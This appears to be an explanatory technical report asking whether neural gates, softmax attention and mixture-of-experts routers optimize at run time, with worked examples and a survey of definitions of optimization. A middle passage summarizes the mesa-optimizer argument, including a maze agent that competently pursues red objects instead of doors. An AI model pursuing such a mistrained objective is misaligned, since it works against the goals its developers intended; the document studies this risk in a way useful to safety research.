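# Training-time and run-time optimization in neural gating, attention and expert routing

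## How gates, attention and expert routers compute their choices

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Many networks contain parts that make selections. A gate controls how strongly a signal passes through, attention weights some tokens above others, and a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Engineers describe these parts as making decisions, which leaves open whether they optimize anything while the network is in use or only apply a rule that an optimizer shaped beforehand.

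### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and most of them are stored in matrices. A typical layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix, often adds a bias (a vector of adjustable numbers), and outputs the result. Running an input through all the layers once, from first to last, is called a forward pass.

A network starts with random weights, so its first predictions are useless. Training requires a measure of how bad they are, called the loss, which *A Gentle Introduction to Deep Learning in Medical Image Processing* (2018) defines as a function that measures the quality of a set of weights. For a language model, the usual loss at one position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 when p is 0.25, 0.11 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 1.

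Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. *Deep Learning and Machine Learning* (2024) writes the rule as

θ := θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, so subtracting it moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², a start at w = 1 gives a loss of 4 and a gradient of −4. A learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. The next step starts from there.

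A real network adjusts billions of weights at once. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) divides the work into a forward pass that ends in a loss, a backward pass that uses the chain rule to compute every weight's gradient (backpropagation), and a weight update. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, which makes the method practical. Each update uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole data set. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) repeated this cycle 100,000 times to train the smaller of their translation models, which took twelve hours on eight graphics processors.

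After training, a standard system runs only the forward pass when somebody uses the model. The text to come does not exist yet, so there is no correct next token to compare the prediction with, and therefore no loss or gradient. The weights stay the same no matter how many requests the model handles.

### A multiplicative gate

The plainest of the selecting parts comes from the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a design from 1997 that reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory along. Suppose that it is reading "the river bank" and has reached "bank". It holds a vector x for the current token, a vector h left over from the step before, and a memory c. *Long Short-term Memory RNN* (2021) gives the forget gate in two lines:

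f = σ(W · [h, x] + b)

new c = f × old c

Here [h, x] is the two vectors joined end to end, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate holds one such value for each entry of the memory. If an entry is 2.0 and the matrix product is 3, the sigmoid gives about 0.95 and the entry becomes about 1.9. If the product is −3, the sigmoid gives about 0.05 and the entry shrinks to about 0.1. An LSTM has two more gates of the same form, each with its own matrix. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook, the input gate controls how much new material enters the memory, and the output gate controls whether the memory influences the output at the current step.

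*Long Short-term Memory RNN* describes the forget gate as deciding what to erase. The word "deciding" is harmless as long as the reader remembers that the formula is a matrix product, an addition, a sigmoid and a multiplication. Training set the values of W and b, but f also depends on the text, so a different sentence before "bank" gives a different f.

### Soft attention

An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into one memory. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the architecture that most language models now use. It instead keeps a vector for every token and uses soft attention to let each position draw on the others directly.

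Three trained matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, respectively. To update "bank", the layer computes a score for each token it can attend to. It takes the dot product of the query of "bank" and that token's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up), then divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries, so they divided by 8. They did this because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push the next function into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

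The next function is the softmax. It turns any list of scores z₁ … zₙ into positive weights that add up to one:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

If the scores of "the", "river" and "bank" are 0, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The output is the weighted average of the three value vectors. If the first entries of those vectors are 1, 4 and 2, the first entry of the output is 3.24, close to the 4 from "river". After this step, the vector for "bank" contains information about rivers.

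Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor. A small change in a score makes a small change in the weights. No weight is exactly zero unless the designers force it to be. In a model that generates text from left to right, they do this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so that no position can use the text after it.

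A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, is an open model that Alibaba released in 2025. Each of its 48 layers has 32 query heads, which share four sets of keys and values.

Since the attention weights must add up to one, a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured where it went in a baseline model: on average 46.7% of the attention landed on the very first token. They then placed a gate behind the attention step,

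Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

in which Y is the attention output, X the vector entering the layer, W a trained matrix and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. It is the gate of the LSTM again, in a different position. With it the output of an idle head can shrink towards zero, and the first token's share fell to 4.8%. OpenAI dealt with the same constraint differently in its open gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a trained bias in the denominator of the softmax, so that the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one.

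### An expert layer with top-k routing

After attention, a transformer passes each token's vector separately through a feed-forward block, which consists of two or three matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them. These blocks hold a large part of the weights. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single block with many parallel ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The modern version goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017), which used layers with up to thousands of experts to add weights without adding much computation per example.

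The part that selects the experts is the router. In current open models it is usually one matrix, with or without a bias. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the standard computation for a token with vector x, N experts and k places:

1. Scores: s = W x + b, one number for each of the N experts.
2. Route: S = the k experts with the highest scores.
3. Gate weights: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where i is in S and the sum runs over S only.
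4. Output: y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts in S.

Step 3 is the softmax from the attention layer, applied to the winners alone.

In this toy example, a router chooses k = 2 of four experts. Attention has produced the vector (1, 2) for "bank" in "the river bank" and (−1, 2) for "bank" in "the savings bank". All the numbers are invented, and real vectors have thousands of entries.

| Expert | Router weights | Bias | Score for (1, 2) | Score for (−1, 2) |
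|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In the river sentence, experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores. Their gate weights are the softmax of 2.0 and 1.0, which is 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 returns (4, 0) and expert 3 returns (0, 2), the layer's output is (2.92, 0.54). In the savings bank sentence, the router uses the same matrix and biases but selects experts 2 and 3, with weights 0.82 and 0.18, because the input vector is different.

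Experts 2 and 4 never ran in the first case. The router computed their scores from the token's vector and its own weights, before any expert had produced an output. Replacing expert 2's weights with random ones would have left its score at 0.5. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the expert was tested on this token, and the layer never compares the outputs that the four experts would have produced.

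Unlike soft attention, top-k routing can also change abruptly when its input changes slightly. If the first entry of the river vector falls from 1 to 0.5, experts 2 and 3 have equal scores. Just below 0.5, expert 2 takes second place, and expert 3's 38% of the gate weight passes to it all at once. Shazeer and colleagues noted these jumps as a theoretical concern but reported that they had caused no trouble in practice.

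Implementations differ in details that seldom affect the argument. The model in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) applies the softmax to all the experts, then picks the top two and rescales their weights to add up to one. In the toy case, the softmax gives 0.60, 0.13, 0.22 and 0.05. Rescaling gives experts 1 and 3 the same weights as before, 0.73 and 0.27, because the common denominator cancels. Other models apply a sigmoid to each score or skip the rescaling, which changes the gate weights but not the route, since softmax and sigmoid both preserve the order of the scores. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token regardless of the router's scores. The most substantial change in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* is to the router's input. An ordinary router receives only the token's current vector, which already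 carries context from attention, while the variant studied in the paper also receives a separate state.

Each of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts, of which k = 8 are active for each token, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). There are about 1.4 trillion ways to pick 8 experts out of 128. A token is routed at every layer, so it passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. It uses 3.3 billion of the 30.5 billion weights. Later models in the family are sparser. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026), has 256 experts per layer with 8 active.

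The routers are tiny. gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and vectors of 2,880 entries, and *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes each layer's router as a single matrix and a bias. That makes 92,192 parameters per layer, or about 0.01% of the model over all 24 layers.

### What stays fixed and what is new

| Mechanism | Fixed once training ends | Computed afresh for each input |
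|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative gate | Matrix W, bias b | Vectors h and x, the gate value, the gated signal |
| Soft attention | Matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, the number of heads, the divisor √d, the masking rule | Queries, keys, values, scores, attention weights, the weighted average |
| MoE layer with top-k routing | Router matrix W and bias b, the weights inside every expert, the number of experts, k | Vector x, scores, the route, gate weights, the outputs of the selected experts |

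Gradient descent produced the matrices and biases in the middle column, and people chose the other values, which are k, the number of experts and the divisor, before training began. Shazeer and colleagues trained their router by backpropagation together with the rest of the network, with extra loss terms to spread the work over the experts, and this is still the usual practice.

A hand-picked setting cannot be changed freely after training, because the trained weights have adapted to it. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026), in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, lowered k in the finished Qwen3-30B-A3B. Average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and common sense fell from 74.4% at k = 8 to 66.5% at k = 4 and 42.0% at k = 2. On two mathematics tests it fell from 78.1% to 56.1% and then to 0.5%. Using fewer experts reduces capacity, but that explains only part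 of the drop. When k is lowered, the remaining gate weights grow so that they still sum to 1 (in the toy case, expert 1 alone would go from 0.73 to 1). The layer's output therefore gets larger, and the layers above receive vectors on a scale that did not occur in training. Kim and colleagues corrected the scale with stored statistics, without retraining, and the k = 4 model recovered to 72.2% on the first set of tests.

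Attention and routing differ in one more way in the right-hand column. In attention, the network computes both the weights and the values being averaged from the current text. A router also computes its selection from the current text, but it selects among experts whose parameters have not changed since training.

Anyone who runs a model with expert routing can record the routers' choices as the model computes them. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* did this with serving software that returned the selected experts and their gate weights for every token at every layer. gpt-oss-20b activates four experts in each of its 24 layers, so it makes 96 selections per token and 96,000 in a thousand-token reply. It computes all of them during the reply, using the same small set of router weights it had at release.

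The router computes a new route for each token, using a rule learned in training. Gradient descent tested that rule against a loss over a huge number of examples and adjusted it each time, whereas the forward pass that applies the rule to "bank" computes no loss. All of the optimization may have happened during training, or some of the arithmetic in a forward pass, which runs through dozens of layers, may itself search for a better answer for the current input.

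## What would count as optimizing at run time

Whether attention or a router optimizes anything at run time depends on what "optimize" means. The loosest candidate definition relies on the idea of an internal action, which the essayist Gwern develops in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay argues that AI systems built only to answer questions will lose out to systems that act, partly because a system that can select its own computations gets better answers with less work. Under the heading "actions internal to a computation", Gwern lists attention, which concentrates processing on some parts of the input, and counts the gates of an LSTM as a kind of attention. The list also includes adaptive computation, in which a network repeats a step on hard inputs and stops early on easy ones. The training loss penalizes each repetition so that the network learns when to stop. Gwern also includes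 mixture-of-experts layers as a way of querying a resource, much like looking something up in a memory.

Attention and routing meet that standard, but it is a low one. An internal action is any step that depends on the input and changes what the network computes next, so an if-statement in an ordinary program qualifies too. Gwern also writes that attention "generally doesn't change the nature of the computation", apart from requiring actions over the input. The layer forms a weighted average whichever token gets the most weight. Listing internal actions does not distinguish optimization from conditional branching, in which a fixed rule picks a computation without comparing how well the alternatives would do.

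### Search by an explicit objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a much stricter definition. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. Similarly, they hold that image classifiers generally do not optimize anything themselves, although gradient descent optimized them for low error.

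"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term mesa-optimizer for a network, produced by gradient descent, that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective. TreeQN, a game-playing network with a tree search that its designers built in, gives an idea of what a mesa-optimizer might look like. It is an open question whether training could produce a similar search on its own. A lookup table that stores the right output for every input cannot be a mesa-optimizer, because it does no search.

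Hubinger and colleagues also offer a reason why training might favour search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates still in play. Suppose that training supplies P bits and that the network will face N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Making the network able to do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of the training budget, and training has to spread the rest over all N kinds. The optimization that reaches each kind of task is then

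(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, with invented values, that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of task, the best x is 5, and search raises the total per task from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5, a negligible gain. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, and search raises the total from 100 bits to 125. Run-time search is worthwhile when the inputs vary so much that training cannot prepare the system for each one.

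Text varies enormously, so the argument gives some reason to look for search inside language models, but it is weak evidence that the search exists. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes the formula as a toy model, and x is limited by the computation available to a network while it runs. The paper also says that for many models of the time, which needed vastly more computation to train than to run, it was more favourable to do most of the optimization in training, which would produce a network of finely tuned heuristics. It acknowledges that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to establish whether a given network is one.

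### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) classifies optimization by when it happens. Direct optimization searches for a good answer after the input arrives. Amortized optimization learns a map from inputs to good answers over many examples and later only applies the map. "Amortized" is an accounting term, used here because the computation needed to learn the map is spread over all its later uses.

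Square roots can be computed by direct or amortized optimization. To find the square root of 100, a direct method can start with the range from 0 to 100, square the midpoint, 50, see that 2,500 is too large, and discard the upper half. After 20 such steps, the remaining range around 10 is about 0.0001 wide, and the method has applied 20 bits of optimization. An amortized method fits a formula in advance. For inputs between 0 and 1, the best-fitting straight line is roughly 0.8x + 0.27, which takes one multiplication and one addition to evaluate. For x = 0.25 it returns 0.47, close to the correct 0.5, but for x = 100, far outside the fitted range, it returns 80 instead of 10.

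Millidge wrote the formulas for a problem in Bayesian statistics. The direct one minimizes KL[q(θ; x) || p(x, θ)], a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A commenter objected that the notation confused answers with the parameters of the network and proposed a simpler pair. With the input x written out in both, they read:

direct: g(x) = argmin_y L(y; x)

amortized: g(x) = f(x; φ̂), where φ̂ = argmin_φ E[L(y, f(x; φ))]

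"Argmin" means the value that makes the expression after it smallest, and E is the average over a training set of inputs x and good answers y. In the direct formula, L scores a candidate answer, and the system has to solve the minimization again for every x. In the amortized formula, L scores the gap between the network's answer and the good one, and the minimization over the weights φ is finished before the network is put to use.

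The savings can be very large. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes a network that answered a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, where solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos also draws the boundary more exactly, by access to the objective. A fully amortized model never evaluates the objective once training is over. A semi-amortized model does, typically in several steps, such as

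yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − α ∇f(yₜ₋₁; x), for t = 1 to K

which is gradient descent on the answer y, with the weights left alone. Training supplies the starting point y₀, and the K steps adapt it to the input at hand. Many working systems mix the two approaches in some such way. AlphaGo, the Go program, used trained networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and ran a tree search on top of them.

Millidge counts almost all current machine learning as amortized, including language models. His structural reason is that direct optimizers typically need a lot of iteration and search, while the forward pass of a standard network has a fixed length, has no recurrence (no layer's output returns to that layer), and does not support the branching that tree search requires. He concludes that a powerful search would be "quite challenging" to implement inside such a network, though he says he is fairly uncertain.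 One possible exception he names is a transformer that solves regression problems given in its input, perhaps by running something like gradient descent.

### Why the difference matters

The input 100 is far outside the range the line was trained on. The search still finds 10, while the line is off by 70. Millidge bases his safety argument on this difference. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily far from what it did before, because it chooses whatever scores best on the objective. An amortized system has only its learned map, so its behaviour in new situations depends on how that map generalizes, and Millidge expects it to stay near what the training data contained. Safety therefore depends mainly on the design of the objective for a direct optimizer, but also on the choice of training data for an amortized one.

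Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about wrong objectives. In one of their examples, developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. An agent that had memorized turns would probably get lost in the new maze, but one that plans its path at run time could pursue the wrong target competently.

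Several commenters on Millidge's post disputed the reassuring half of the claim. One said that modelling a distribution does not make a system benign, since almost any behaviour can be described as distribution modelling. Another argued that an agent with unlimited training experience would also have encountered the undesirable solutions that a search would find, and would learn to produce them. Both replies seem right. Generalization limits what an amortized system can do, but with broad enough training that limit may be loose.

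A third commenter gave a practical example of an objective that can be used either at run time or in training. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. At run time, developers can generate many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. In training, they can use the scores to adjust the language model, which afterwards produces a single answer without using the reward model. According to the commenter, research on the effects of optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model found a different mathematical relationship in each case.

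### Iteration and depth

The most direct challenge to Millidge's post came from a commenter who disputed the structural part of his argument. The commenter wrote that people link direct optimization to recurrence largely out of a habit inherited from graph search, and that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Feed-forward networks, which pass information only from earlier layers to later ones, are a large and varied class.

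Two constructions support the commenter. In the first, a designer can lay out the K gradient steps in Amos's formula as K successive blocks of layers that each run once, because K is fixed. This network has fixed depth and no recurrence, but it uses the gradient of the objective at every step. The second needs no gradient steps and works when there are few options. A layer can score all of them in parallel and output the best one.

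Fixed depth limits how many steps can depend on one another. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, so a search with thousands of successive rounds cannot fit into one forward pass, whatever the model's weights are. But a language model generates text in a loop, running one forward pass per token and feeding each new token back in as input. Millidge acknowledges this and suggests that a model asked to write out its reasoning performs a very basic kind of direct optimization. His structural argument therefore applies to long searches inside a single pass. A short search, or one over a handful of options, could still fit.

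The same commenter added that language models imitate goal-directed people quite well, which suggests that something close to search happens inside them. Another commenter doubted this, because training on so much data may have produced heuristics that look goal-directed without search. Experiments with Sokoban are relevant to this disagreement. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

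Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights according to rewards. The networks had no planning module and were not given the rules of the game. The best one was recurrent and updated its internal state three times per move. After a billion steps of play it solved 99% of the test levels, but a large feed-forward network solved 96% and a simpler one 92%. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that a network iterates, and even poorer evidence that it searches.

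Guez and colleagues then made the recurrent agent stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, so the network could compute for longer before its first move, and the agent solved considerably more levels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated the test with up to five thinking steps, on levels harder than those in training, and also found an improvement. The weights were the same with and without the pause, so the gain came from computation at run time.

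*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examined what happens inside the network while the agent waits. The network's plans grew longer and more complex, and in one example six thinking steps prevented a mistake that the agent otherwise made. But thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore. The network evidently refines a plan, though apparently by a method other than A*. Improvement over time alone does not show that it compares alternative plans.

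Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so this was less of a problem for them. They saw little point in a definition that excludes a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether such a network counts depends on the algorithm it runs internally. In practice, the two definitions may never differ on familiar levels, but they can on unfamiliar ones, where an imitation may fail when a search may not.

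### Steering without comparing options

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) objects that a definition based on search leaves out much of what people call optimization. Demski distinguishes selection from control. A selection process, such as gradient descent on a network's weights, constructs a candidate, receives a score for it and tries another, and only the final output matters. A heat-seeking missile is a controller. It senses the target and corrects its course during its single flight, and never tries out a second trajectory. It may predict the target's path with a simple model and compute the correction from a formula. Thermostats and plants also steer without any apparent list of options.

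A chess program does both control and selection. It exercises control by playing the current game well, move by move, and it chooses those moves by searching through the possible ones, which is selection. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents at some point before they contain a search, and suspects that the distinction may be more between kinds of analysis than between kinds of object.

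The objection works against anyone who equates steering with search, because a gate that compares nothing could still be part of a system that steers towards a target. Such a system needs feedback, meaning information about the effects of what it has already done. A router has no feedback within its own layer, since it computes its scores before any expert there has run. Feedback is possible across layers, because the vector that enters layer 20 contains whatever the experts in layer 19 contributed. A later router could therefore, in principle, make up for an earlier poor choice. The wiring alone doesn't show whether this happens, but an experimenter could look for it by altering an early route and observing whether the later layers compensate.

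### Redescribing a rule as a maximizer

The broadest objection is that every rule maximizes something. For any rule g, we can define a score u(y; x) that equals 1 if y = g(x) and 0 otherwise, and g then picks the highest-scoring output on every input. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

This construction is empty, because nobody can compute u without already knowing g. It also doesn't count as optimization if optimization is defined by its usefulness to an observer. The wiki entry *Optimization*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, calls optimization a viewpoint that an observer takes on a process when its outcome is easy to predict from a target. Someone playing against Stockfish, a strong chess program, can predict that it will win far more easily than which moves it will make. The score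 u doesn't make the outcome easier to predict in this way.

The viewpoint doesn't settle a harder case. An impossibly large table of the best reply to every chess position would win just as predictably as Stockfish. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) notes that when something is very good at achieving an outcome, predictions about the outcome may be guiding its behaviour, or earlier selection may have shaped the behaviour to fit, and often it is a mixture of the two. We can't distinguish these from success alone, or from a mathematical redescription of the system. For example, softmax weights exactly solve a maximization problem, but this is also true in an untrained layer with random weights.

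A system can optimize at run time without having aims of its own. Gwern's essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, who argued that Google Maps is a tool and not an agent because no utility function drives its actions, although one could fit such a function to any set of actions. In the same passage, Karnofsky describes the software as scoring several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displaying the best, which is a search by an explicit objective. A search inside an attention layer or a router would therefore not by itself make the model an agent.

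### Four questions for a trained network

The disputes above suggest four questions to ask about a network, or part of one, while its weights stay fixed. The list is original to this report, but each question has a precedent in the works just discussed.

1. Does the system evaluate an objective on this input?
2. Does it compare alternatives by that objective?
3. Does more run-time work improve the result?
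4. If the objective changes while the weights stay fixed, does the choice follow?

A score counts as evaluating an option only if it depends on what the option would do with the input. Without this condition, every router would count, because it scores all its experts and takes the highest, which resembles an exhaustive search. But a router's scores do not depend on what the experts would compute, as the toy example with "bank" showed. A score based on the experts' actual outputs for the token would meet the condition.

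Search differs from steering in that it compares candidates. The square-root search tests a midpoint against x and discards half of the candidates, whereas a missile that computes its correction from a formula has no candidates to discard. Evaluation and comparison together amount to direct optimization. In ordinary software, one can check for both by reading the code. Nobody wrote down a trained network's algorithm, so experimenters often have to infer it from what happens when they add computation or change the objective.

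If a system does better with more computation, that is at most weak evidence that it is optimizing at run time. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with eight experts per token than with four, but running more experts is not in itself a search. A system may also be optimizing even if extra time doesn't improve its results, because it may have already compared all its options.

Changing the objective is a sharper test. If the square-root search has to match y³ to 100 instead of y², it returns 4.64 instead of 10, while the straight line still returns 80. But a network can change its choice to suit the objective without searching, if it was trained on many objectives and learned to use the one given in its input. And a network that does search would fail the test if its objective were built into its weights, because an experimenter could not change the objective without changing the weights.

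Three simple systems show how the answers combine.

| System | Evaluates an objective on this input | Compares alternatives by it | Improves with more run-time work | Choice follows a changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, the gap between the room and the set temperature | No | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program that searches | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually | Yes |

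A thermostat controls temperature without searching over possible actions. It responds when somebody turns the dial from 18 to 22 degrees, but it does not work out how warm the room would become with the heater on and with it off. The room approaches the target over time because the heater warms it, and computing for longer on the same temperature reading would change nothing.

The lookup table gets four negative answers even if its entries are perfect. An exhaustive search may have produced the entries, but it ended before anyone used the table. If the players agreed that the loser would take the prize, the table would still return winning moves.

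The chess program generates moves, scores the positions they lead to, and usually plays better when it can look further ahead. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score where the program compares moves, the program starts playing to lose, even though no weight in its evaluation network has changed.

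## What the mathematics of softmax attention shows

For any list of scores, the softmax weights are the only weights that maximize a certain simple objective. Physicists have long known this theorem, and anyone who holds that attention optimizes at run time can cite it. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) applies it to the transformer and concludes that the forward pass of attention performs optimal inference. The theorem is correct, but it is less clear that a layer optimizes anything by computing these weights.

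### The problem that attention weights solve

Suppose that a layer must divide one unit of attention among n keys with similarity scores s₁ … sₙ. Call the shares p₁ … pₙ. None of them may be negative, and they must add up to one. The objective is

J(p) = Σ pⱼ sⱼ + τ H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

The first term is the average score, which is highest when the best-matching key gets the whole share. H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 when one key gets the whole share and log n when all n keys get equal shares. The temperature τ sets how much evenness counts relative to similarity.

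To find the maximum, attach a multiplier λ to the condition that the shares add up to one, and set the derivative for each share to zero:

sⱼ − τ(log pⱼ + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for pⱼ gives exp(sⱼ/τ) times a constant that is the same for every key. Since the shares add up to one, the constant must be 1 / Σ exp(sₗ/τ), and the result is the softmax. The entropy term makes J strictly concave, so the softmax is its only maximum. In a transformer, the scores are the raw dot products and τ is √d. Dividing the dot products by √d first and using τ = 1 gives the same weights.

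In the example of "the river bank", the scores were 2 for "river", 1 for "bank" and 0 for "the". With τ = 1, three ways of dividing the attention compare as follows (each figure is rounded separately):

| Weights on "river", "bank", "the" | Average score | Entropy | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax: 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.832 | 2.408 |
| Equal: 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.099 | 2.099 |
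| All on "river": 1, 0, 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |

No other division does better than 2.408, because J can be rewritten as

J(p) = τ log Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) − τ KL(p || softmax)

The KL term, the same measure of distance between distributions that Millidge used, is zero only when p is the softmax. The maximum is therefore the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, here log 11.107. Lowering the temperature shifts weight towards the top key, "river", which gets 0.51 at τ = 2 and 0.87 at τ = 0.5.

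The title of Litman's paper refers to optimal transport, the study of how to move mass from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. In this reading, the query is a single source, the keys are the destinations, and the cost of sending attention to a key is the negative of its similarity score. The problem is "one-sided" because nothing limits how much attention a key can receive.

### Sparsemax and top-k routing

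Entropy acts here as a regularizer, a term that keeps the solution away from extremes, and other regularizers lead to other attention rules. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, wanted weights that can be exactly zero. Their rule, sparsemax, results from replacing τH(p) with −½ Σ pⱼ². The solution is

pⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − t)

with the threshold t chosen so that the weights add up to one. An algorithm can find t by sorting the scores and working out how many of them stay above it. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1 and "river" takes all the attention. If "river" scored only 1.5, the threshold would be 0.75 and the weights would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0. In a test on judging whether one sentence follows from another, sparsemax performed about as well as softmax, with attention on fewer words.

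Top-k routing fits the same scheme. Each expert gets a weight of 0 or 1, exactly k experts get a 1, and the selection maximizes their total score. In the toy MoE layer, the router gave the four experts scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5 for the river sentence. Top-k selects experts 1 and 3, whose total of 3.0 is the highest of the six possible pairs. This holds in general because if a set left out an expert that scored higher than one of its members, swapping the two would raise the total. The gate weights on the selected experts then maximize J over those experts alone.

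Calling a router optimal is therefore as formally justified as calling an attention head optimal, although the pair it selects is best only by the router's own scores.

### Attention as a step down an energy

A different argument concerns the output of attention and not its weights. A Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982, stores patterns and repairs a damaged one in steps. Each step lowers a number called the energy, and the process settles at a low point, ideally at a stored pattern. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for vectors of real numbers. With stored patterns x₁ … x_N and a current state ξ, its energy and its update are

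E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + constant

new ξ = Σ pᵢ xᵢ, where p = softmax(β x₁·ξ, …, β x_N·ξ)

The update is the attention formula, with ξ as the query, the stored patterns as both keys and values, and β = 1/√d. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeated updates bring the energy down to its value at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

As a small example, suppose a network stores the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 4, and starts from the damaged pattern (0.8, 0.2). One update gives (0.917, 0.083), and the energy, leaving out the constant, falls from −0.482 to −0.502. Further updates approach (0.979, 0.021), where the energy is −0.505, so the first update achieves almost nine-tenths of the possible decrease. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is typically enough when the stored patterns are well separated, with an error that shrinks exponentially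 as the separation grows. This matters for the comparison with transformers because each transformer layer runs only once. If the patterns lie close together, the updates instead converge to an average of several or all of them. By their account, heads in the first layers of trained transformers mostly average over everything, and heads in higher layers average over subsets.

*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) describes the update as a gradient-descent step of size one, because the gradient of the energy E is ξ minus the updated ξ. The paper adds noise to these steps to sample new patterns near the stored ones. It also concludes that every attention head implicitly minimizes E.

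This inference is too strong for a trained transformer. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) specifies that the match is exact for a single head with no learned projections. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) points out that when the values differ from the keys, as they generally do in trained models, the output is still a softmax lookup but not necessarily a step towards an energy minimum. A transformer also passes its vectors through a fixed stack of different layers, and doesn't usually repeat one update until the energy settles.

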